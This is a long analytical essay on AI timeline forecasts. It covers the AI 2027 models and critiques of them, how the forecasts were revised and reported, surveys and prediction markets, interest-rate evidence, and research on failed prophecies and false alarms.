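*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) sets out the models that supported the date. To reach its "superhuman coder" milestone, an AI company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

The first model behind AI 2027 extends METR's time horizons, starting from 15 minutes at 80% success in March 2025 and doubling every 4.5 months at first. Lifland's median estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder would need was ten years, with an 80% range of one month to 1,200 years. He gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, 45% that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and 10% that each would take 10% more. The second model starts from scores on RE-Bench, a test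 of machine learning research, and adds time for each way real work is harder than the benchmark.

In June 2025 a blogger called titotal published a long critique of these models, aimed largely at the shape of the assumed growth curve and at how little the starting value mattered. The arithmetic shows why this is a serious problem. If each doubling takes 10% less time, n doublings take

T = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1 months

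which stays below 45 months however large n is. Every horizon, even an infinite one, would then arrive by December 2028. The table gives the time needed to reach a horizon of ten working years, or 20,000 hours, from the real starting point and from an absurd one. It leaves out the models' other adjustments, such as AI speeding up research.

| Each doubling takes | Starting from 15 minutes | Starting from 15 milliseconds |
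|---|---|---|
| As long as the one before | 73 months | 145 months |
| 5% less time | 51 months | 73 months |
| 10% less time | 37 months | 43 months |

Starting from a system 60,000 times less capable delays the result by about six years if every doubling takes the same time, but by less than seven months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In the second case, the date depends largely on the assumed 10% and hardly at all on METR's measurement of where AI stood in 2025. Lifland and Jurkovic had reasons to expect some acceleration. For people, at least, going from one-month to two-month projects seems a smaller step than going from one day to two. But this doesn't justify choosing 10% over 5%, which shifts the date by more than a year.

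The forecasters agreed that a graph they had shared on social media didn't represent the model's typical path. They dropped one of their arguments for acceleration and accepted that RE-Bench perhaps didn't belong in the model. They accepted that they should have displayed the acceleration assumption more prominently, but denied hiding it. They defended their guess at the highest possible RE-Bench score as better than fitting no curve at all.

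The team also found mistakes of its own. Corrections in May 2025, before the critique appeared, moved Lifland's results from 2027 to 2029 in the first model and from 2028 to 2030 in the second. A programming error that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research along the way had shifted the results by about nine months. In December 2025 the team replaced both models.

These problems weakened the models more than Lifland's own forecast. His April 2025 median for a superhuman coder was already later than either model's result, partly because he allowed for the models being wrong. In July he moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033, citing the corrections and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down.

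### Later, then sooner

The medians below come mainly from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. An automated coder is a somewhat easier milestone than a superhuman coder. AI reaches it once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo, AGI | Lifland, AGI | Kokotajlo, automated coder | Lifland, automated coder |
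|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | | |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | | |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | | |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

Lifland's mid-2030 looks like a return to his original 2030, but the original figure was for the harder milestone.

Over a longer period, the dates have moved much further, mostly earlier. Kokotajlo's answers in 2018 implied a median of around 2070, and by the end of 2022 he had reached 2027. Lifland went from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 at publication. People who say the two keep postponing the date are counting only the changes since 2025.

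Between January and April 2026, METR revised its tasks and published results for new models, which kept to the fast trend. In the same period, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo's change shortens the wait for any given number of doublings by 27%. Both also saw coding agents becoming far more useful and popular. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release.

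Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon that he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, that change alone brings his date forward by about six months. The change may be sensible, since nobody knows what horizon the job requires. But this part of the revision comes from a lower requirement, which a measurement of AI progress can't confirm.

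Judgement also explains much of the gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts. Lifland, answering a reader on the AI Futures Project blog, guessed that beyond the model's settings the biggest difference was "a pure vibes-level difference". When Kokotajlo extends the progress of coding agents, he intuitively arrives at an automated coder in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while Lifland feels that it will take longer.

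The next revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened the forecasts slightly in August. It combines estimates based on time horizons, productivity and revenue. As of 24 November, the AI Futures Project had listed no newer timelines update on its blog. The August forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If a law or a company's own caution slowed development, the milestones would come later even if the forecasters had judged the technology correctly.

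### What the headlines compared

Newspapers picked up the story in January 2026, when the median forecasts were at their latest. The Irish Examiner's headline, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, gave the impression that the expert had set a date for doomsday and then moved it. The article did mention that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess for fully autonomous coding and that some of the team expected it later.

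The AI Futures Project objected to coverage in several papers, including the *Guardian* and the *Independent*. Some articles implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Others compared Kokotajlo's old modal year, 2027, with his new median, December 2030, which made his forecast appear to have slipped by about three and a half years. Comparing median with median gives about two and a half years, which is still a considerable delay.

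The project admitted that the comparison was tricky because it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. A footnote on the front page had said from the start that the medians were later than 2027, but the project didn't add a clear note to the introduction until November 2025. Under *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the project told a reader that it had written to every publication. Only one replied, denying that anything was wrong.

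### Grading the first year

The story's margins contain forecasts that anyone can check. The table compares some of them with the best results at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI reported in its review of other people's forecasts.

| Test | Forecast for mid-2025 | Forecast for early 2026 | Result at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 65% | 80% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 85% | | 80.9% |
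| Cybench, computer security contests | | 85% | 82% |
| RE-Bench, machine learning research | | 1.3 | 1.13 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own 2025 predictions in February 2026, and by April they were describing events as moving roughly 65% as fast as in the story. At that pace, a year of the plot takes about eighteen and a half months. In August they raised the figure to between 70 and 90%. Counting from April 2025 and assuming that the pace stays constant, the dates become:

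| Pace relative to the story | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | March 2027 | December 2027 |
| 90% | June 2027 | April 2028 |
| 70% | January 2028 | February 2029 |
| 65% | March 2028 | May 2029 |

The pace of progress relative to the forecasts differed widely between tests, so the overall grade depends on which tests the graders include and how they weight them. If the story's "mid-2025" means the start of July and "early 2026" means the middle of February, a straight line between its OSWorld forecasts reaches 72.6% in late October, about seven months after publication. Real systems took up to nine months to reach that score, so their pace was at least 75% of the forecast pace. On SWE-bench Verified, AI had still not reached the forecast for the start of July by the end of December, so its pace was less than a third of the forecast pace.

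Other measures are just as mixed. AI 2027 gave OpenBrain $35 billion of revenue for 2026. Anthropic took in about $17 billion from July to September, and if sales held at October's rate, it would pass $35 billion in the second half of the year alone. Time horizons, however, are well behind the scenario. AI 2027 projected that by March 2027, if growth kept speeding up, AI might complete tasks that take a person *years*, with 80% reliability. METR measured an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in March 2026. Reaching even one working year within twelve months of that would require the horizon to double every 39 days, more than twice as fast as METR's fastest estimate.

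The best evidence for the story's central mechanism is that AI seems to be speeding up AI research. In the story's January 2027, OpenBrain's newest AI can triple the company's pace of algorithmic progress, while the previous model could only double it. "AI 2027" attributes about half of all AI progress to algorithms, so tripling that pace would make overall progress twice as fast, and doubling it would make overall progress 1.5 times as fast. The METR researchers found that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, mostly thanks to AI. That is in the same range, though outsiders can't check the finding.

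Lifland and Kokotajlo have an obvious interest in a good grade, though 65% isn't especially flattering. Because they published numbers in advance, outsiders can redo the grading and challenge the weighting, which would be impossible with a vague prediction that 2025 would feel different. A more serious problem is that the grade covers only the part of the story that was easier to predict. AI 2027 said when it was published that its forecasts through 2026 mostly extended straight lines, while those from 2027 on relied on AI speeding up AI research, so a good grade for 2025 is weak evidence about that acceleration.

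Test scores also can't settle a disagreement about how well the tests measure progress towards human-level AI. Epoch AI points out that someone who thinks benchmarks measure this poorly can expect rapid progress on them and still think human-level AI is far off. It calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, a group that has also published views on AI timelines.

### Would society keep up with OpenBrain?

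Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that AI is a normal technology, would object to the AI 2027 scenario even if every capability in it arrived on time. In their view, firms and governments take years to reorganise around a tool, and people decide how much power to give it. The AI 2027 side replied in the essay *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

Part of the objection doesn't apply to the story, because nearly everything important from March to December 2027 happens on OpenBrain's own computers, and no hospital or insurance company has to change how it works. OpenBrain also keeps its best systems to itself. Where large institutions do appear, they can be slow. In late 2026, bureaucracy and purchasing rules make it hard for the American defence department to adopt OpenBrain's products. Narayanan and Kapoor can still ask whether research would speed up that much when experiments need scarce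 computing power, but "AI 2027" allows for this. In the story, a workforce equal to 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times human speed, makes algorithmic progress only four times as fast.

The objection is much stronger against the years after 2027, when the scenario has robots building more robots and most of the economy becoming automated within about two years. AI 2027 relies on rivalry here. According to Lifland, a country that refuses to put AI in charge of its industry expects to be crushed by one that does. Rivalry can make governments reckless, but a new factory still needs parts, power and trained staff before it can start up. AI 2027's answer would be that superintelligent systems could solve such problems far faster than people do.

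The later period matters most for a claim about the last normal year. A reader could accept everything that "AI 2027" describes inside OpenBrain and still agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about when a teacher's or a plumber's working day would change.

### Was the year worth printing?

About a million people visited the scenario's site in its first few weeks. It is impossible to tell how many came because of the year, since Alexander's writing and Kokotajlo's reputation must also have drawn people. Lifland hoped that a concrete story would feel more pressing than an abstract argument, and a date surely helps with that.

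AI 2027 can be checked against its dated milestones and the numbers in its margins, and it would be just as checkable under another title. If December 2027 passes without superintelligence, that won't refute anyone who gave it less than an even chance of arriving by then, but readers who remember only the title will probably count the forecast as a failure.

Some people in the field expected this. One critic complained that "AI 2027" was trading credibility in 2027 for attention in 2025. Another reader thought the title would hardly matter, because nobody would object to the year if AI no longer looked like a normal technology at the end of 2027, and if it still did, calling the story "AI 2029" wouldn't have helped. That seems too generous, since a superhuman coder arriving in 2029 would vindicate much of the argument and still make "2027" look wrong.

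The authors chose the name "AI 2027" after a survey, and one of them later wrote that it hadn't been his first choice. They considered changing it as misreadings accumulated, but thought that would take a lot of effort only to repeat what they had been saying all along. A subtitle giving a probability would have been easy to add in April 2025, but the people who most needed that caveat had to find it in a footnote.

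In July 2026 the same group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it calls the least bad plan it knows of. This time the year in the title isn't the group's most likely date for AGI, so anyone who reads the new title as they read the old one will wrongly think the forecast has slipped by thirteen years.

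## What do forecasters, surveys and markets say now?

The AI Futures Project's median dates are earlier than those in most surveys, but they are not the earliest. Other current estimates for roughly human-level AI range from 2027 to 2098.

Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who submits one, has two long-running questions about general AI. AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences since 2016. It published the fourth round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but respondents answered in December 2024. The dates below come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a standing panel. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's most recent answers about AGI. The news site Cybernews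 polled 103 researchers in October, as described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The table also includes Jack Clark's probabilities for an AI that builds its own successor, and OpenAI's target for an automated researcher.

| Source | Date of answers | Event | Condition | Median or probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weaker question | 26 October 2026 | One system passes four tests, including a Turing test and an old video game | None | September 2027 |
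| Metaculus, stronger question | 26 October 2026 | One system passes four harder tests, including a two-hour Turing test and building a model car | None | November 2030 |
| AI Impacts, tasks | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Science continues without major disruption | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | None | 2098 |
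| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI outdoes top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | It happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | Same | 2047 |
| Cybernews poll | 1–9 October 2026 | AI does a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as a well-trained person | None | 47% say it exists already or will within two years |
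| Jack Clark | May 2026 | AI builds its successor with no human involvement | None | About 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | An automated AI researcher | None | March 2028 (a goal, not a forecast) |

OpenAI's target can't be compared directly with the medians, because a company can sensibly aim for a date it has only a one in three chance of meeting. Headlines tend to present targets as forecasts. In October 2025, for example, TechCrunch reported Sam Altman as saying that OpenAI "will have" such a researcher by 2028.

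The institute's 2050 date assumes that the event happens this century. The median expert gave that an 80% chance and, if it does happen, a 25% chance of it coming by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Without the assumption, the chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. This calculation is rough, because it combines medians that may come from different people, but the claim that "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates the panel's confidence.

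### What changes when the question changes

The best evidence on how wording affects forecasts comes from AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, which gave different versions of the questions to random groups (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Some estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated the same for every *occupation*. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

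An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Slow adoption can't explain the 69-year gap, because both questions were only about what would be feasible. Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether respondents really expect machines to do everything better than people several generations before all jobs can be automated. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they point out that only the task question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The people who got the occupation question had also just given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and for a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about that last job may well have led them to give a later date for all jobs.

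The same survey contained a second experiment. Half the respondents gave the number of years until there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that machines could do every task. The other half gave the chance of this happening within 10, 20 and 40 years. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows the effect in the raw answers, before any curve fitting. People who named years typically said the chance would reach 50% in 20 years, while people who named probabilities typically gave a 30% chance within 20 years.

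The headline year also depends on how analysts combine the answers. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. Adamczewski pools tasks with occupations and takes the median instead of the average, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He isn't sure the median is the better method, but he is more confident that nobody should reduce the survey to one year. He also finds that the task result has been far more widely reported than the occupation result. Journalists who quote 2042 from the latest round without 2098 are likewise leaving out the occupation result.

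His analysis also shows that the median hides wide disagreement. A quarter of the respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%, so the median date reflects few respondents' views.

Wording matters even more when the event is unlikely. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025), a critique posted online, describes an earlier survey by the institute about human extinction by 2100. When asked for a percentage, the median respondent said 5%. When asked for odds of one in some number, with examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median respondent said about one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

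The critique focused mainly on a question about scenarios for AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked panelists how their fellow panelists would later judge the outcome, but reported the answers as the chances of each scenario. A forecaster who expects 28% of her colleagues to call progress slow may still be nearly certain that it will be fast. According to a comment under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it then revised its report. The institute's AGI question also relies on the panel's later judgement, but it asks for the chance that a majority will agree, which is easier to interpret. If the panel were slow to agree, the date would still be later than the technology warrants.

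### What changes when people are asked again

AI Impacts has put nearly the same two questions to researchers four times.

| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The dates have come closer since 2022, but not steadily. Between 2016 and 2022, the task date hardly moved, while the occupation date moved 28 years later. Between 2022 and 2023, the task date moved 13 years earlier. Yet the same researchers' forecasts for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website, moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 moved later. So the large change came from the broad question about the distant future, where people have the least evidence.

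Earlier surveys make the 2042 median look less like the end of a long trend. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 with a median between 2040 and 2050. By 2019 the median was 2060, and Zhang and colleagues found that people who had also answered in 2016 had moved from 2062 to 2076. These surveys asked different groups and used different definitions, so they don't form one continuous series. Still, researchers in 2012 and 2013 gave about the same date as researchers in 2024, with a swing of ten or twenty years in between.

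Metaculus's two questions have moved differently from each other.

| Copy from | Weaker question | Stronger question |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | | April 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The 2022 figures come from a comparison by Hadshar, a researcher who worked with the Forecasting Research Institute, and the February figure comes from Longterm Wiki. The October 2025 figures appear on the page for the weaker question itself, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020).

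From October 2025 to July 2026, the weaker question's median moved ten months later, while the stronger question's moved eight months earlier. The weaker question's shift roughly matched the time that had passed, so the wait until its median date stayed at about two years, as it would if the monthly chance of the event were constant. By October 2026 that wait had fallen to ten months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra between July and October, which may well have caused the drop, but these figures alone aren't enough to establish that.

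The weaker question has also become an odd measure of AI. It requires one system to pass four tests that date from 2020 and include pronoun puzzles, school mathematics and the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A forecaster who thinks today's models could do this may still give a later date because she doubts that anyone will run the tests. In the October copy, a quarter of the crowd's probability fell before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some forecasters had probably not updated their entries, and others may think that a qualifying system already exists.

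### What changes with who is asked

Staff at AI companies expect faster progress than almost anyone else. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study done at Anthropic, compared the expectations of American adults with those of the company's employees. It found that 91% of employees expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of employees think AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, while only 5% of American workers expect this of their own work.

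Anthropic's staff may know more, since they use the most advanced models every day. They may also have joined because they already expected rapid progress, and many of them write software, which AI does unusually well. Among both the staff and the public, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and the relationship is about equally strong. So the two groups seem to disagree more about how capable AI will be than about what capable AI would do to jobs.

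Specialists also disagree with each other. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. All accepted that AI could come to improve itself, but those at universities were more sceptical than those at AI companies that this would lead to explosive growth. AI Impacts' latest survey probably includes too few company researchers, according to Portfolio, because it finds people to invite through conferences where AI companies now publish less. Only 10% of those invited replied. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns of a bias in the other direction, since people who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to become AI researchers.

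When groups answer the same question, though, the gaps can be small. The institute's experts and superforecasters were only three years apart on AGI. The median forecasts for when an AI will complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) estimates that, across all the panel's questions, about half of the variation in experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between them and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

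### Where two decades come from

The forecast on Metaculus's stronger question is November 2030, about twenty years earlier than the expert panel's 2050. Nobody has put both questions to both groups, so any estimate of how much each cause contributes to the gap is partly guesswork. The two groups answered five or six months apart, which probably explains two or three years of the gap, judging by how far the Metaculus median moved over the summer and autumn.

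Differences in definition could easily account for most of the rest. Metaculus requires four tests, and a system might pass them all without being able to replace an accountant. The institute requires AI to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks they are paid for, in every such occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person, so falling short in one occupation is enough to delay that date. AI Impacts got a gap of 56 years in 2024 from two definitions that look almost equivalent, so a gap of twenty years between two that plainly differ needs no special explanation.

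Who answers also matters, but the size of that effect is harder to estimate. Metaculus forecasters choose which questions to answer, and people who expect AGI soon may be keener to answer one about AGI. A thinly traded play-money market on Manifold that copies the stronger question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, gave a later date, with an expected year of 2036. But an expected year is an average, so a few bets on the 2080s can pull it well past the median.

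Clark's probabilities are compatible with nearly all of these dates because his event is much narrower. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that AI companies may automate their own research before most other work, since it is mainly digital, often has clear measures of success and is the work they understand best. It also reports that GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. An AI could build its successor in 2028 even if the last of the institute's occupations were not automated until 2050, though many people who expect the first would expect the second well before 2050.

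### The interest-rate test

Unlike survey respondents, investors lose money if they are wrong. *AGI and the EMH* (2023), by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish, therefore uses real interest rates, the return on lending after inflation, to test whether markets expect transformative AI. EMH stands for the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know.

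People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save now and good reason to borrow. People who expect to be dead in ten years have little reason to save either. In both cases there is less money to lend, and borrowers must offer more to get it. The standard formula is

r = ρ + δ + γg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth of consumption per person and γ is how fast extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. If everyone expected growth of 30% a year, it would be 31%. A 10% yearly risk of extinction with ordinary growth would make it 13%.

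However, the test is less sensitive because investors are uncertain. A bond that pays out in thirty years is worth almost nothing today to someone who will be either dead or extremely rich by then. An investor who gives such an outcome a probability p should therefore pay about that fraction less for the bond, which raises its yearly yield by −ln(1 − p)/30.

| Chance of extinction or an enormous boom before the bond pays out | Rise in a 30-year real yield, in percentage points |
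|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 |
| 25% | 0.96 |
| 50% | 2.3 |
| 90% | 7.7 |

Thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded about 1.5% when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish published their argument, and they concluded from this that markets weren't expecting transformative AI within thirty years. The yield rose from slightly below zero at the end of 2021 to around 2.5% in 2025, but roughly two thirds of that rise came before the release of ChatGPT, while the Federal Reserve was raising rates to fight inflation. Government borrowing or the cost of building data centres could explain the rest.

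Yields at that level are strong evidence that investors as a whole don't think a boom or extinction is nearly certain. They are weak evidence against a 10% or even a 25% chance, because other influences on yields would hide the effect. The rate on a one-year loan would be a better test of claims about 2027, since a 10% chance of extinction within the year should raise it by more than ten percentage points.

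There are several objections to this reasoning. The formula assumes that the people who lend will share in the growth. If workers expect AI to take their jobs, or the gains to go to a few shareholders, they may save more, which pushes rates down. Uncertainty about the future also makes people save. An investor who expects a boom will also have trouble correcting the price, because she may have to bet against bonds for years before she is proved right, and she can't profit if the outcome is extinction. Investors as a group may also not have considered the possibility. For example, American share prices reached a record on 19 February 2020, weeks after news of Covid-19 emerged.

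Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined how bond yields moved around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields tended to fall and stayed lower for weeks. On the standard theory, this means that investors lowered either their growth forecasts or the probability they gave to extreme outcomes. Perhaps the models were less powerful than some investors had hoped or feared. But the study covered only a limited number of releases, and other news moves bond prices in the same weeks. Yields would also have fallen if investors saved more because they feared AI would reduce their incomes, which would mean they were taking AI seriously.

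### What these numbers mean for normal life

Nearly all the forecasts so far concern AI's capabilities. The institute's panel came closest to forecasting AI's effect on society when it rated the technology's likely impact by 2040 on a scale by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Experts gave level 8 a 35% chance on average, and levels 9 and 10 together another 35%. Superforecasters gave levels 9 and 10 together about 32%. Both groups had raised their ratings since the summer of 2025, superforecasters by more than experts.

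An impact like agriculture's would end normal life by nearly any definition. An impact like electricity's is harder to classify, because people had decades to get used to it.

The median forecasts on Metaculus are that about 40% of Americans will have a job five years after AGI, compared with roughly 60% today, and that the world economy will grow 7.4% a year. If AGI arrives in November 2030, as the Metaculus crowd predicts, these forecasts are for late 2035. The changes would be enormous, but only 28 people answered the question about jobs and 35 the one about growth, and the middle half of the jobs forecast runs from 18% to 56%.

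Scott Alexander is unusual in giving separate dates for the capability and its effect. In *My AI Opinions*, he puts a 25% chance on AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He then estimates how long it would take after that for AI to do half of those jobs, with a 25% chance of less than three years and a 50% chance of less than ten. If the two estimates were independent, there would be about a 6% chance that the capability arrives by 2027 and AI does half of those jobs within three years, by about 2030. They probably aren't independent, since he thinks a very capable AI might speed up its own adoption, so his real figure may be higher. Adding his median delay to his median date for the capability gives the mid-2040s.

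Nobody asked these forecasters any of the four questions that would test Little's claim, such as whether career advice will still work, and none of their forecasts gives a probability that 2027 will be abnormal. The closest forecasts are about AI capability. For example, traders in Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?* gave a 15% chance, and Clark gave a 30% chance that an AI would build its own successor by 2027.

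## What does an error about the year cost, and how can one plan without a date?

The harm from getting the year wrong depends on what people do because of it. Someone who believes that 2026 was the last normal year but changes nothing loses very little if 2027 is ordinary. A student who leaves university over the same belief could lose years of higher pay, and people who ignore a correct warning may lose more.

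### Why people name a year

Writers rarely explain why they chose a date, but a few of the cases above give some evidence. Von Foerster's doomsday helped him argue for birth control, and Brooks needed dates to score his predictions every year. Lifland wanted "AI 2027" to feel urgent, and the same group later used 2040 as the year for a plan.

There is less evidence about money. If promises of AGI prop up the market value of AI companies, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect, executives have a reason to promise that it will come soon. But an executive who works with the newest models every day may simply believe the date, so the incentive isn't proof of a motive.

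A deadline also makes people think harder about what they are claiming. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes a conference where most of a panel of well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has worked on the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could *not* do within two years. After a silence, two panelists gave tentative answers. One named a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking any, and the other named a score of 80 to 90% on a test of what pronouns refer to, where the best result was then 50 to 60%. Within months a new method scored about 70%, still below the predicted limit but much closer to it.

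### When the date passes

The best-known account of a failed date is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. It concerns Dorothy Martin, a housewife in the Chicago area who believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages. In 1954 she came to believe from these messages that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. The psychologists and their paid observers joined the group by posing as believers.

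According to their book, the group made little effort to win converts before the date. When no saucer came, Martin announced a new message: the group had spread so much light that God had spared the world. Her followers, who had turned away most reporters, now went looking for them. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when a belief clashes with what they know. Someone who has given up a job for a belief can't easily drop it, but can ease the discomfort by persuading others to share it.

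*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) argues from newly unsealed research notes that this account is largely false. The group had been recruiting for months. Charles Laughead, a doctor who handled its publicity, had written to more than fifty editors and publishers, and the group was planning a book. When newspapers took up the story in December, Laughead said cheerfully that even a man with a million dollars "couldn't buy this kind of publicity". *When Prophecy Fails* also treats similar events differently. When Martin spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a cemetery salesman in early December, the psychologists presented this as part of a period of little recruiting. They presented an hour and a half with an Air Force sergeant on 18 December as an example of zeal.

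The researchers also influenced what they were observing. Martin's followers treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. On the night itself he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. She wrote the message about the light only after he came back and said his doubts had gone. Kelly says that Martin afterwards recanted and the group broke up.

Some people doubt that this refutes Festinger's theory. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief, for its article *Alarm Bells Went Off*, that the focus on recruiting was narrow, since Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFOs deepened after the prophecy failed. A reader commenting on *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, an online discussion of the paper, pointed out that on Kelly's account the psychologists themselves fit the theory very well, because they went on to convince the world of their prediction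 after it had failed.

Martin came to accept that nobody can predict such events to the day, but she kept the wider belief and continued to channel aliens for years under the name Sister Thedra. I expect many people who named a last normal year to give up the date and keep the belief too. They would have better reason to, because a normal 2027 is only weak evidence that 2030 will be normal.

One small group, about a third of it researchers and their observers, is poor evidence about people in general. Dawson (1999) reviewed studies of other groups and concluded that many survive a failed prophecy, though for more complicated reasons than Festinger gave. Kelly answers that surviving groups are easier to find than those that vanished. He reports that of five groups an earlier review counted as survivors, two fell apart at once and a third lost many members. Studies of a Pentecostal group, a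 Baha'i group and the Jehovah's Witnesses also did not find the burst of recruiting that Festinger predicted.

### False alarms and missed storms

A failed date may also make people who never believed it less likely to act on the next warning. The best evidence on this comes from American tornado warnings, about three quarters of which are false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared parts of the country where this share, the false-alarm ratio, differs. They ran a regression on tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 to estimate the ratio's effect while holding other factors constant. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher (a typical amount of variation between places and times), they expected 12 to 29% more deaths and 14 to 32% more injuries. The ranges come from calculating the ratio over different areas and periods.

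That is a large effect, but Simmons and Sutter didn't observe whether anybody ignored a warning. They used deaths and injuries as a stand-in for people's response, and they acknowledged this limitation, as Black and Ashley (2011) note in *The Relationship between Tornadic and Nontornadic Convective Wind Fatalities and Warnings*.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people within a month of a tornado warning what they had done in response. Residents of counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter or otherwise protect themselves. They estimated that when the share of false warnings was ten percentage points higher, the odds of acting were about 18% lower. But people seemed not to know how common false alarms were. About 65% rated their frequency at 1 or 2 out of 10, although in most areas more than half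 of all warnings were false. It is hard to see how people could learn to ignore warnings from false alarms they don't notice, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution about their result.

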